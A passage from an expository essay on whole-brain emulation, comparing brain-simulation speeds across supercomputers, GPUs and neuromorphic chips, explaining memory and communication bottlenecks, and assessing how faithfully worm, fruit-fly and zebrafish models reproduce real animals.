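| Cerebellar cells, 2000 | 244,016 | not given | 1 to 4,500 compartments | 128-processor Cray | 4,500 |
| Random network, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | point | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| Sheet of cortex, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | 6 compartments | IBM Blue Gene | 5,942 |
| Mouse-scale cortex, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | point | IBM Blue Gene, 4,096 processors | 10 |
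| K computer network, 2010s | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | point | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
| Human-scale brain, Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | 14,012 GPUs | about 120 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | point | 32 GPUs | 15 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | multi-compartment | 145,728 nodes | up to 32 |
| Human-scale brain, LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | 18,432 nodes | not published |
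| Cortical microcircuit, 2026 | 77,169 | 300 million | point | 4 Graphcore chips | 0.044 |

These factors span eight orders of magnitude, and much of that range has little to do with brains. Izhikevich's 2005 simulation ran 4.3 million times slower than real time, but it used only 27 processors. If it had spread perfectly over 27,000, one second of activity would have taken 72 minutes instead of 50 days.

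A simulation's speed depends as much on the neuron model as on the machine. In 2000 Howell and colleagues simulated 16 Purkinje cells (the large output neurons of the cerebellum's cortex), each divided into 4,500 compartments, with input from 244,000 much simpler granule cells. Simulating two seconds of activity took two and a half hours. In 2006 Djurfeldt and colleagues used six compartments per neuron, and simulating one second took 99 minutes. Most of that computation went to synapses.

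A year later, Frye and colleagues at IBM brought the slowdown factor down to 10 on the same family of supercomputer, nearly 600 times smaller than Djurfeldt's. They used point neurons that seldom fired and time steps of a full millisecond. They also packed all the spikes travelling from one processor to another into a single message. *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (Modha, 2007) describes the target as one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex, with about 8 million neurons and 8,000 synapses per neuron. Frye's model had 6,300 synapses per neuron.

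In IBM's later runs, the advantage shrank quickly as the network grew and became more active. According to *Digital Twin Brain*, simulating one second of brain time took 33.6 seconds with 16 million neurons and 65 seconds with a rat-scale model of 58 million. A cat-scale model with 1.6 billion neurons ran 643 times slower than real time at an average firing rate of one spike per second, and the slowdown grew in proportion to that rate. At three spikes per second, it would be about 1,900 times slower.

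### Models with as many neurons as a human brain

Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published the human-scale run of 2024. Their model had over four times as many synapses as the one on the K computer and ran 20 times faster, so the hardware and software together processed synapses about 90 times as quickly.

Lu's group had no human connectome to work from, so the model wasn't a copy of anyone's brain. They took the broad pattern of connections between regions from brain scans and used guesses generated by the program for the individual connections. The model had about 560 synapses per neuron, where a human brain has about 2,000. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that it also didn't store each synapse individually. An emulation would have to. If computing time rises in proportion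 to the number of synapses, simulating the full 170 trillion would raise the slowdown factor from 120 to about 430 on the same machine, supposing they fitted in its memory.

A larger run followed in September 2026, when Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on most of the LineShine supercomputer. They divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks, set the number of neurons in each from the volume of grey matter on a scan, and drew the connections at random to match a map of the brain's fibre tracts. They kept the strengths of the synapses fixed because they judged that there was too little evidence to set plasticity rules for a whole brain. The main stage of the run took about 48 minutes of computation, but the paper doesn't state how much brain activity this covered, so readers can't calculate a slowdown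 factor. The run was slower than the K computer's if the 48 minutes covered one second of activity, but more than twice as fast as Fudan's if they covered a minute.

The run does show that a human-scale model can make good use of a larger machine. Quadrupling the nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made the whole-brain model about 3.8 times faster. This is an encouraging sign that more hardware could bring simulations closer to real time, at least when they start out slow.

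A third project, involving the German supercomputer JUPITER, has not measured how fast a network about the size of the human cortex would run. Futurism reported that a team had shown that such a network, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, could run on JUPITER, but the underlying work by Golosio and colleagues is more modest. They ran networks on up to 1,024 GPUs of another machine, Leonardo, and estimated larger cases by having four GPUs each build their share of a network whose other parts did not exist. This tests whether the network would fit in memory and how long it would take to set up, but no spikes travel between neurons, so there is no simulation to time.

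### A mouse cortex in more detail

An impressive recent run simulated a much smaller brain with more detailed neurons. In November 2025, a team including the Allen Institute in Seattle and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The team used the Allen Institute's modelling software to turn biological data into a working model, and a simulator called Neulite to solve the equations for the neurons and their separate branches (University of Electro-Communications, 2025).

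One second of activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate, according to GeekWire. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute said in the same article that detailed simulations are often thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, cites a recent, detailed model of the rat's touch cortex that needs about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, which is roughly 860 times slower than real time.

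The Fugaku mouse model ran 32 times slower than real time. A human brain has about 6,500 times as many synapses as that model and 9,500 times as many neurons. A human-sized version with the same level of detail would therefore run 200,000 to 300,000 times slower than real time on the same machine, assuming enough memory and perfect scaling.

### Small circuits that outrun the brain

A standard test for simulators is the Potjans-Diesmann microcircuit, a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface. It has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with about 3,880 synapses each. The neurons fire 3.2 times a second on average, and the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Since everyone runs the same model, differences in speed come from the hardware and software. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*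 (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) collected the best results. In this table, an FPGA is a chip whose internal circuits engineers can rearrange for a particular job.

| Hardware | Year | Speed (real time = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 2019 | 1 |
| One FPGA | 2024 | 1.3 |
| Two nodes with ordinary processors | 2022 | 1.9 |
| One gaming GPU | 2023 | 3.7 |
| 35 FPGA boards | 2023 | 20 |
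| Four Graphcore chips | 2026 | 22.7 |

Schöfmann's own group set the record of 22.7. It used chips that Graphcore designed for machine learning. Each chip has 1,472 small processor cores, and each core has its own 624 kilobytes of fast memory beside it. A core can read any item in that memory in six clock cycles. A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, which take far longer to read.

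The circuit barely fits on four chips. When Schöfmann and colleagues spread it over eight, halving each chip's work, the speed dropped to at most 15.6 times real time, because the extra time spent sending messages between chips exceeded the time saved on computation.

Fast memory of this kind is also scarce. At the same density, 170 trillion synapses would fill more than two million Graphcore chips. The microcircuit shows how fast a simulation can run when the entire model sits close to the processors. Nobody has managed this for a model anywhere near the size of a brain.

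Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons more directly, involve similar trade-offs. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, uses many simple processors and a network designed to carry spikes. Its designers planned for ticks of one millisecond. At the finer tick, it first ran the microcircuit 20 times slower than real time, and it reached real time only after programmers redistributed the work on synapses to suit this model. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth limit synaptic precision, the delays between neurons and how the neurons can behave.

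BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, runs continuously instead of in ticks. The voltages in its analogue circuits follow equations like those of a neuron, about a thousand times faster than in the brain. But each chip holds only 131,072 synapses, with 256 for each neuron circuit, so Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the microcircuit alone would need more than 2,000 chips. A human brain would need about 1.3 billion. A thousandfold speed-up is evidently possible for small networks of fairly simple neurons, but that doesn't show it could be kept with a billion chips wired together.

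### Where the time goes

Large brain simulations use only a small fraction of the computing speed available to them. Feng and colleagues sustained 24 million billion operations a second on LineShine, about 1.1% of the combined peak of the nodes they used. That is close to the percentage the whole machine achieves on the HPCG benchmark. The Fugaku team's estimated rate was under 2% of the rate its nodes reach on the standard supercomputer test. At the test rate, its mouse cortex simulation would have run 1.7 times faster than real time instead of 32 times slower.

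A simulator goes through four steps in each tick. First, every core updates its own neurons and records which ones fired. The software then gathers those spikes into lists, and the chips exchange the lists. Finally, each core looks up the synapses that the arriving spikes reach and adds their effects to the receiving neurons. In Schöfmann's runs, the last step took the most time and updating the neurons took the least, as expected with such simple neurons.

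Exchanging the lists becomes harder as a model spreads over more chips, because any neuron may have targets almost anywhere. In the LineShine run, each process (one of 16 separate programs on each node) sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average, typically in messages of 357 bytes. Network links work efficiently only with packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes, so messages that small would use about 4% of a link's capacity. Golosio and colleagues call exchanging spikes the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons, whether the nodes use GPUs or ordinary processors. With more elaborate neurons, arithmetic takes up a larger share of the run time, which may be part of why the Fugaku model could use nearly the whole machine.

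A spike takes time to travel along an axon, so the computer doesn't have to deliver it at once. In Feng's model the average delay was 76 ticks. The software sends the urgent spikes first, then uses spare moments to send others early, bundling those that are going the same way. This made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than the standard method, in which every process receives many spikes it doesn't need. But some connections had a delay of only one tick. And when Feng and colleagues ran half a brain on all 18,432 nodes, the computation on each node became too short to cover the time spent sending messages, so using eight times as many nodes gave less than six times the speed.

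Memory causes the other delay. One neuron's synapses lead to targets scattered all over the machine, so a core has to keep accessing distant memory addresses to do only one or two additions at each. Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated this problem in 2008. The amount of memory a dollar could buy was growing tenfold every 4.8 years, but memory access time was on course to take 18.9 years to improve tenfold. They suggested that emulations might need many processors with their own small memories instead of a few powerful ones. The chips that now hold the microcircuit record broadly fit this description. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware limits for emulating mammalian brains.

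### A tenth of a millisecond at a time

A brain simulation has to compute its time steps in order, because what the neurons do in one step depends on which spikes reached them in earlier steps. One machine can't simulate Monday afternoon while another is still simulating Monday morning, so the only way to speed up the simulation is to finish each step sooner.

This leads to a simple limit. If a tick covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, or 100 microseconds, then a simulation running at N times real time must complete each tick in

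100 / N microseconds.

Within that time the chips must update their neurons and look up the synapses. If any connection between chips has a delay of one tick, they must also exchange their spikes. The Graphcore record works out to 4.4 microseconds per tick on four chips and 6.4 on eight.

In the event-driven version of the richer 2025 scenario, a human brain needs 34,000 H100 GPUs for memory, with about 2.5 million neurons on each chip. Updating those neurons takes some 870 million operations per tick, or 13 microseconds at the chip's full general-purpose speed. With each neuron spiking once a second on average, about half a million synapses on each chip receive a spike in every tick. If each of these events moves 64 bytes to or from memory, the traffic takes 11 microseconds at the chip's top memory speed. Scattered reads and writes are much slower, and at 10% to 30% of the top speed the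 same traffic takes 36 to 107 microseconds.

To run in real time (**N = 1**), the simulation must finish each tick within 100 microseconds. The arithmetic fits easily, and a chip can do much of it while waiting for memory. Sending spikes across the cluster should take several microseconds, since Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on LineShine's network and a message may need a few hops. Real time looks achievable, but only if the simulation uses memory reasonably efficiently. At the slow end of the range, memory traffic alone would take more than 100 microseconds.

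At **N = 5**, the limit falls to 20 microseconds. The arithmetic still fits, but the memory traffic fits only if the chips reach more than half their top rate, which is unlikely with scattered synapses. The messages must also fit within the limit. Doubling the number of chips would halve the arithmetic and memory traffic per chip but probably slow the exchange of messages.

At **N = 100**, each tick has to finish within one microsecond, which is less time than a single hop takes on LineShine's network. Adding chips can't fix that, because sending one message would still take longer than the tick. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 metres in a microsecond, so the obstacle at this speed is mainly the switching equipment rather than the laws of physics.

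Engineers could make the limit ten times looser by using ticks of one millisecond, as Frye's team did in 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that capturing the timing of spikes needs a resolution finer than about 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds, so a one-millisecond tick might be just good enough for point neurons. It is too long for neuron models that include ion channels, which open in about 0.1 milliseconds. Engineers could also put strongly connected regions on the same chip, so that only connections with long delays cross the network. If the shortest delay between chips were one millisecond, the chips could exchange spikes once every ten 0.1-millisecond ticks. This would reduce the demands on the network but not on memory.

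### How far could better hardware go?

Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run close to real time. They noted that most simulations of their day ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, and attributed this to "research practice". Neuroscientists weren't trying to hold conversations with simulated brains, so they picked the largest model their computer could hold, simulated the few seconds they needed to compare with an experiment, and waited as long as the computer centre allowed.

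Izhikevich's 27 processors support that reading, and so does the good scaling on LineShine. But someone emulating a human brain can't choose a smaller model to get a faster run, as a neuroscientist can. Sandberg and Bostrom's expectation depends on a computer being large enough to hold the whole brain with plenty of speed to spare, and on its network keeping up as engineers add chips. They acknowledged the second condition, writing that smaller simulations run faster only until communication between processors limits them. The drop from 22.7 to 15.6 on the microcircuit is a clear example, although it occurred at a speed that would be excellent for an emulation.

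The 2026 projection of about five times human speed assumes a cluster of 20,000 GPUs. This is fewer than the 34,000 above because the projection also assumes that a copy can discard many of its weakest synapses and store some numbers less precisely. The less precise arithmetic cuts neuron updates to about 11 microseconds per tick. That leaves 9 microseconds for synapses and messages at five times real time, but no time for them at ten times.

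That seems right as a rough ceiling for GPUs, and perhaps generous, because it depends on moving scattered synapse data much more efficiently than usual. It also assumes that memory needs determine the size of the cluster. Chips with more memory close to their cores would raise the ceiling.

Hanson thinks emulations could run up to a million times faster than people, because electronic circuits switch so much faster than neurons. A spike lasts about a millisecond and a transistor can switch in well under a nanosecond, a ratio of more than a million. The argument holds only if hardware can be as parallel as the brain, with a circuit for every neuron or small group of neurons, and if signals between circuits speed up as much as the circuits do.

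At a million times real time, a 0.1-millisecond tick lasts a tenth of a nanosecond. A Graphcore core takes about 3 nanoseconds to read one number from its own memory. Even a machine with a separate core for each neuron and no network could therefore run at most about 30,000 times faster than real time. If the neuron needs 345 operations per tick, as the five-compartment model does, and the core does one per clock cycle, the limit is about 500 times real time.

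So ordinary digital chips can't reach Hanson's millionfold speedup, however many of them there are. That would take circuits that carry out a neuron's whole update at once, or analogue circuits like those in BrainScaleS-2, which already run a thousand times faster than biology. Neighbouring neurons would also have to sit very close together, because light travels only 3 centimetres in a tenth of a nanosecond. Signals between distant brain regions would have more time, since a delay of 10 milliseconds along an axon shrinks to 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels 3 metres. A compact machine laid out roughly like a brain might therefore reach this speed in principle, but there is no design for one that could hold 170 trillion adjustable synapses. The speed of individual circuits is poor evidence that such a machine is feasible, for the same reason that Turing's thousandfold margin was poor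 evidence that emulations would be fast.

### Can a mind be sped up at all?

The biologist PZ Myers doubted in 2012 that faster hardware would help. He argued that brains depend on timing. Axons conduct at different speeds, synapses weaken with use and then recover, and some cells respond to tiny differences in when two signals arrive. He didn't think one could simply speed up the simulation and expect all this to keep working. Defenders of emulation answered that the computer can speed up the emulation's surroundings too, so that simulated eyes and ears deliver signals at a pace that matches the simulated brain's speed.

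The answer works for everything inside the computer, because a model's delays and recovery times are quantities in its equations, measured in brain time. If a synapse takes 500 milliseconds to recover, it recovers after 5,000 ticks, however fast the computer runs. In practice, the microcircuit has run 20 times slower than real time on one machine and 22.7 times faster than real time on another. Schöfmann and colleagues found that the fast version's firing rates, gaps between spikes and correlations between neurons matched those from an established simulator on ordinary processors. Myers's objection would apply to speeding up only some parts of a brain, or to an analogue chip whose circuits didn't all speed up by the same amount.

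Simulating the surroundings takes computing power in proportion to the speed, but even at five times real time it would take far less than simulating the brain.

The outside world would not speed up with the emulation. To an emulation thinking at five times human speed, a colleague's ten-second sentence would seem to last 50 seconds. It could think, read or work on something else while it waited. If it controlled a robot, the robot's limbs would seem to move at a fifth of their normal speed, and learned movements that rely on quick feedback from the muscles would probably fail unless the software slowed the emulation down. To an emulation running at 1/120 of human speed, the same sentence would seem to last a twelfth of a second, so somebody would have to record it and play it back slowly.

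## Would a copy behave like the brain it was taken from?

Speed is useful only if the copy behaves like the original, and critics have several reasons to doubt that it would. How much those reasons matter depends on what the copy is for. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a mind emulation, which is detailed enough to produce a mind, from a person emulation, which reproduces one particular mind. A copy with the wrong memories or temperament could reason well and still fail as a person emulation.

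Nobody can test this on people yet, but researchers have built models of worm, fly and fish brains and compared them with living animals. The models matched the animals surprisingly well on short reflexes, but there are almost no results on learning.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome doesn't record how strong each synapse is, so modellers usually treat the number of synapses between two cells as the strength of their connection. They also train software to guess from a synapse's appearance which chemical it releases. The chemical usually determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets, so a wrong guess can make an inhibitory neuron excitatory in the model.

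Some of the brain's chemical signals don't follow the mapped connections. Neuromodulators such as dopamine, and small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, can drift through the tissue, and they are partly why a hungry animal and a well-fed one react differently to the same food. Zanichelli and colleagues note that, in the animals they reviewed, sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulatory signals. Datasets that combine the wiring and activity of the same animal are extremely rare, so a model often combines one animal's wiring with electrical properties taken from others.

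### Different settings, same activity

A modeller can try to recover the missing numbers by recording a living brain and adjusting the model until its activity matches, but a good match doesn't guarantee the right numbers. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They varied the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells, and found that very different settings could produce almost identical rhythms, which neuroscientists call degeneracy.

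A model fitted only to a synapse's quiet periods could be wrong in busy ones. Suppose that each spike uses up a fraction p of the synapse's store of transmitter, and that its effect on the next cell is p times the amount in the store just before the spike times a sensitivity q. One synapse has p = 0.2 and q = 10, and another has p = 0.4 and q = 5. With a full store of 1, a spike has an effect of 2 at either synapse, so they respond identically to occasional single spikes. In a burst too quick for the store to refill, the fifth spike has an effect of 0.82 at the first synapse (2 × 0.8⁴) and 0.26 at the second (2 × 0.6⁴). A model with the wrong p and q could therefore match the quiet periods but be wrong about the fifth spike by a factor of about three.

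Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, because two models that agree in normal conditions may disagree when something changes. They therefore want experiments that interfere with the brain, for example by switching chosen neurons on or off with light.

Degeneracy also makes emulation somewhat easier. If many settings produce a working rhythm, a copy doesn't need every number exactly right to work. But this helps less with emulating a particular person than with emulating a mind in general, since two settings that both work may belong to two different individuals.

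### Small errors in a chaotic system

Even if every parameter were right, a copy would soon stop tracking the original. In a chaotic system, a small error grows roughly exponentially:

error after time t ≈ starting error × 2^(t/T),

where T is the time the error takes to double. Suppose, purely for illustration, that T is 50 milliseconds. A computer using 64-bit numbers starts with rounding errors of about one part in 10¹⁶, and 53 doublings make an error of that size as large as the signal itself. That takes less than three seconds. Carrying twice as many digits would only stretch it to a little over five.

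Even the original brain would behave differently if it could be rewound by a minute and run again, because ion channels open and close partly at random and synapses sometimes fail to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom use a softer standard, which requires only that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Some defenders of emulation promise more than this. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on what uploading an animal would involve, compares emulation to the programs that run Nintendo 64 games on a laptop exactly as the console would. A game console can have an exact emulator because its chips treat every voltage as a 0 or a 1, which removes small electrical errors at each step. Neurons similarly fire either a whole spike or none, but the spike's timing can vary continuously, and any timing error passes to the next cell.

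### Copies that cannot learn

Plasticity is much harder to model than firing. Lasting changes in synaptic strength take minutes to hours, and synapses form and disappear over days to weeks. These slower changes depend on which genes a cell switches on and which proteins it makes, and most brain models include neither.

Researchers have formulas for how synapses change when someone stimulates them in a particular pattern, often in a dish, but nobody knows whether these formulas hold during ordinary life. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same synapses in a living brain for days, in enough detail to see what was happening inside them. Microscopes that show that much detail work on dead tissue, so researchers can see each synapse at only one point in time.

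Most models keep each synapse at a fixed strength. A copy built this way might respond plausibly for only seconds or minutes. If the copy instead used a slightly wrong rule for changing synapse strength, the errors could build up. A rule that made synapses 1% too strong each day would leave them about 35% too strong after a month if nothing corrected the excess. Real brains have ways of correcting such imbalances, and the copy would need to model those accurately too.

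In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons thinks any viable emulation must include a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulators such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model has all four.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986 and have since mapped about ten individual worms.

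The most advanced worm model is probably BAAIWorm, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It combines multi-compartment neurons with a soft, muscled body in a simulated environment. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review of worm-inspired AI, describes how a model of this type links neural excitation to muscle contraction and then to body movement. What the body senses feeds back into the neurons.

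BAAIWorm can move like a worm, including zigzagging towards an attractive target. But its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn. It also doesn't model any particular worm, and it covers only basic movement, a small part of what living worms do.

Davy Deng, who works on digital brains at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone must contain too little information. Scientists have had the worm's wiring for decades and still can't reproduce its brain activity. Deng wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

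Deng is probably right, but forty years without a working copy is weaker evidence than it seems. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have still recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once. Worm neurons also communicate mostly through gradual changes in voltage, so the simple spiking models that work fairly well for flies don't suit them.

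### Feeding a simulated fly

The best evidence that wiring determines much of a brain's behaviour comes from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome and used software that predicts transmitters to determine whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. The neurons' electrical properties came from earlier studies of flies, so the only free parameter was how far a single synapse moves the next cell's voltage.

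Shiu's team tested the model on a reflex. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the feeding tube on its head. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. The team made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at 100 spikes a second, and the activity reached MN9 in every run. They then shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones. MN9 fired in only one of 100 shuffled versions, which shows that the response depended on the fly's particular wiring.

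Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the reflex. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight triggered MN9. Five of the ten are necessary for the reflex in living flies. Silencing these in the model reduced MN9's firing by more than 20% in three cases and by a smaller amount in a fourth.

A broader test covered 106 cell types in the feeding region of the brain. The team activated each type in the model, then used light to activate the same type in living flies:

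| | Living fly extended its proboscis | Living fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of 106 types, or 95%. That figure slightly overstates its skill, because most types don't move the proboscis and a model that always predicted "no" would score 87%. Its positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of 11 were correct, while a random choice would be right about 13% of the time. It found 10 of the 14 types that trigger the movement.

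The model also correctly predicted that a poorly understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar. In a separate test on grooming, activating touch neurons on the antennae switched on a small set of cells that match the known grooming circuit.

The model's failures are just as informative. A cell type called Phantom triggers the proboscis in living flies but not in the model. Phantom appears to promote feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to remove. Another cell type, Usnea, is important in living flies but apparently not in the model. Shiu's team suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides only in Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if Usnea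 had been silenced.

The wiring, a guess at each neuron's transmitter and one adjustable number were enough to predict much of a brief reflex. Shiu and colleagues didn't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. The model also doesn't simulate hunger, so its response to sugar would be the same before and after a large meal.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating, with a display of flickering neurons alongside. Shiu was by then the company's head of engineering. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious than the announcement.

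The program runs in a loop. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers virtual dust, software activates the matching sensory neurons in a version of Shiu's brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and passes simple instructions to NeuroMechFly, an existing physics-based model of a fly with 87 joints. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

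| Behaviour | What the brain model supplied | What other software supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in a neuron called oDN1, read as forward speed | A controller trained to imitate walking flies moved the six legs |
| Turning | Activity in two neurons, DNa01 and DNa02 | A hand-chosen conversion into turning, and the same leg controller |
| Grooming | The path from touch neurons on the antennae to descending neurons | A controller that carried out the leg movements |
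| Feeding | The path from taste neurons to MN9 | The virtual body |
| Vision | Almost nothing that affected behaviour | A separate published model of the fly's visual system |

In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into steps, but Eon's simulated fly has none of these neurons. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short list of rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body controller with a built-in gait can turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a tidy step. A better controller therefore makes it harder for a viewer to notice that the brain model is wrong.

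These critics aren't hostile to emulation. Carboncopies exists to promote it. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, wrote that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

An experiment at the University of Washington supports the same point. Bing Wen Brunton's team connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly's body and got the fly to walk. They used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, says he thinks even a random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon did it.

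This criticism seems decisive about the walking, but less convincing about how the fly chose what to do. Although The Transmitter reports that Eon joined the parts with reinforcement learning, Eon's account says that its team picked the neurons to read and set the conversions by hand. If so, no training at that point could have turned nonsense from the brain model into sensible commands. Shuffling the connections in 2024 almost always disconnected sugar from MN9, so a fly with a shuffled brain would probably fail to eat. Eon could have checked this by running the whole demonstration with a shuffled connectome, but its account doesn't mention such a test.

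Brunton's warning applies more directly to models that train a network built from the connectome. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the wiring of an adult fly's brain as the fixed structure of an artificial network, then trained the network by reinforcement learning to control a virtual fly's movements. Their result shows that a network with a fly's wiring can learn to walk, but not that it controls walking the way a fly's brain does.

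Eon lists learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger and arousal among the things its fly model omits. The model reads only a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons. Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

A newer connectome could fill the largest anatomical gap because it includes the nerve cord as well as the brain. Google Research, Janelia and collaborators in Cambridge published it in September 2026, mapping 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million connections in an adult male fly, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Within days, hobbyists were using it to control characters in Minecraft and Doom. Their videos have the same weakness as Eon's, since a game character can look purposeful whatever is driving it. A more useful test would be whether the nerve cord's wiring can coordinate six legs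 without a trained controller. *The Fly in the Machine* also reports that Eon's fly behaves with 91% accuracy, but Eon's account contains neither that figure nor a measurement that could produce it.

### Forecasting a fish's brain

Young zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at work through a microscope. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old fish for about two hours in *ZAPBench*. They held its head still but left its tail free, and moved a projected scene in response to its attempts to swim. The fish went through nine conditions, including flashes, drifting patterns and darkness.

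The recording serves as a forecasting test. A model receives either four seconds or four minutes of activity and has to predict each neuron's activity over the next half-minute. The score is the average absolute difference between the predicted and recorded activity. Lueckmann's team kept one of the nine conditions entirely out of the training data so that models couldn't succeed by memorisation alone.

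Most of the trained models beat simple predictions, such as assuming that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The best model overall worked directly on the three-dimensional video. Models that received a separate activity trace for each neuron seemed to make little use of the other neurons' activity, which suggests that they had learned the activity patterns of individual cells more than how the brain works.

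These models are neural networks trained on brain activity without the brain's wiring, so none of them is an emulation. The dataset is valuable because the team also preserved the same fish's brain and imaged it with an electron microscope. Once specialists finish tracing the neurons, researchers will have both the wiring and nearly whole-brain activity of a single vertebrate, and can measure how much the wiring improves the forecasts.

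The recording is a limited standard for emulation because it captures one frame every 0.9 seconds, while a spike lasts about a millisecond, and it measures calcium, which only roughly follows spiking. The scoring can also penalise a faithful copy. If a neuron is active in 10% of frames, at unpredictable moments, a model that always predicts silence is wrong 10% of the time, while a perfect emulation, active equally often but at its own unpredictable moments, is wrong 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Over longer periods, it makes more sense to compare patterns, such as how often neurons fire and which ones fire together.

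### What would count as a good copy?

A model can easily match recorded activity for the wrong reasons, because circuits with different properties can produce the same activity (degeneracy). Chaos also prevents it from matching that activity moment by moment for long. A better test is to disturb the animal and the model in the same way and compare their responses. Shiu's comparison of 106 cell types was a test of this kind, and Zanichelli and colleagues want the field to combine such tests with tests of behaviour in a simulated body.

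Carboncopies argues that researchers should check the model's internal activity as well as its behavior. A living fly has a ring of neurons whose activity tracks which way it is facing, like a compass. An emulated fly should develop the same pattern as it turns, even when it has no task. Reaching the food is much weaker evidence of a faithful copy, since an ordinary robot can do that.

Checking that an emulation copies one particular fly would take another experiment. A laboratory could train one fly to avoid a smell, leave its sister untrained, and scan both. Only the emulation of the trained fly should avoid the smell. A scan that only counts synapses might miss the difference, because a memory can change the strength of existing synapses without adding new ones. Passing this test would be far better evidence of uploading than walking realistically.

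Even then, people would disagree about how good a copy has to be. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who works on brain mapping, told the McGovern Institute that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means.

### Is there a level to copy?

Schulman (2009), in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, suspects that the search for the right level of detail may never end. Engineers designed computers in separate layers, so one can explain what a web browser does without mentioning transistors, and the same program can run on very different chips. But nobody designed the brain, and changes in its chemistry alter the mind, just as changes in the mind alter the brain. Schulman therefore calls the mind a "tangled hierarchy". Copying it would then require copying every level that affects it, perhaps down to elementary particles.

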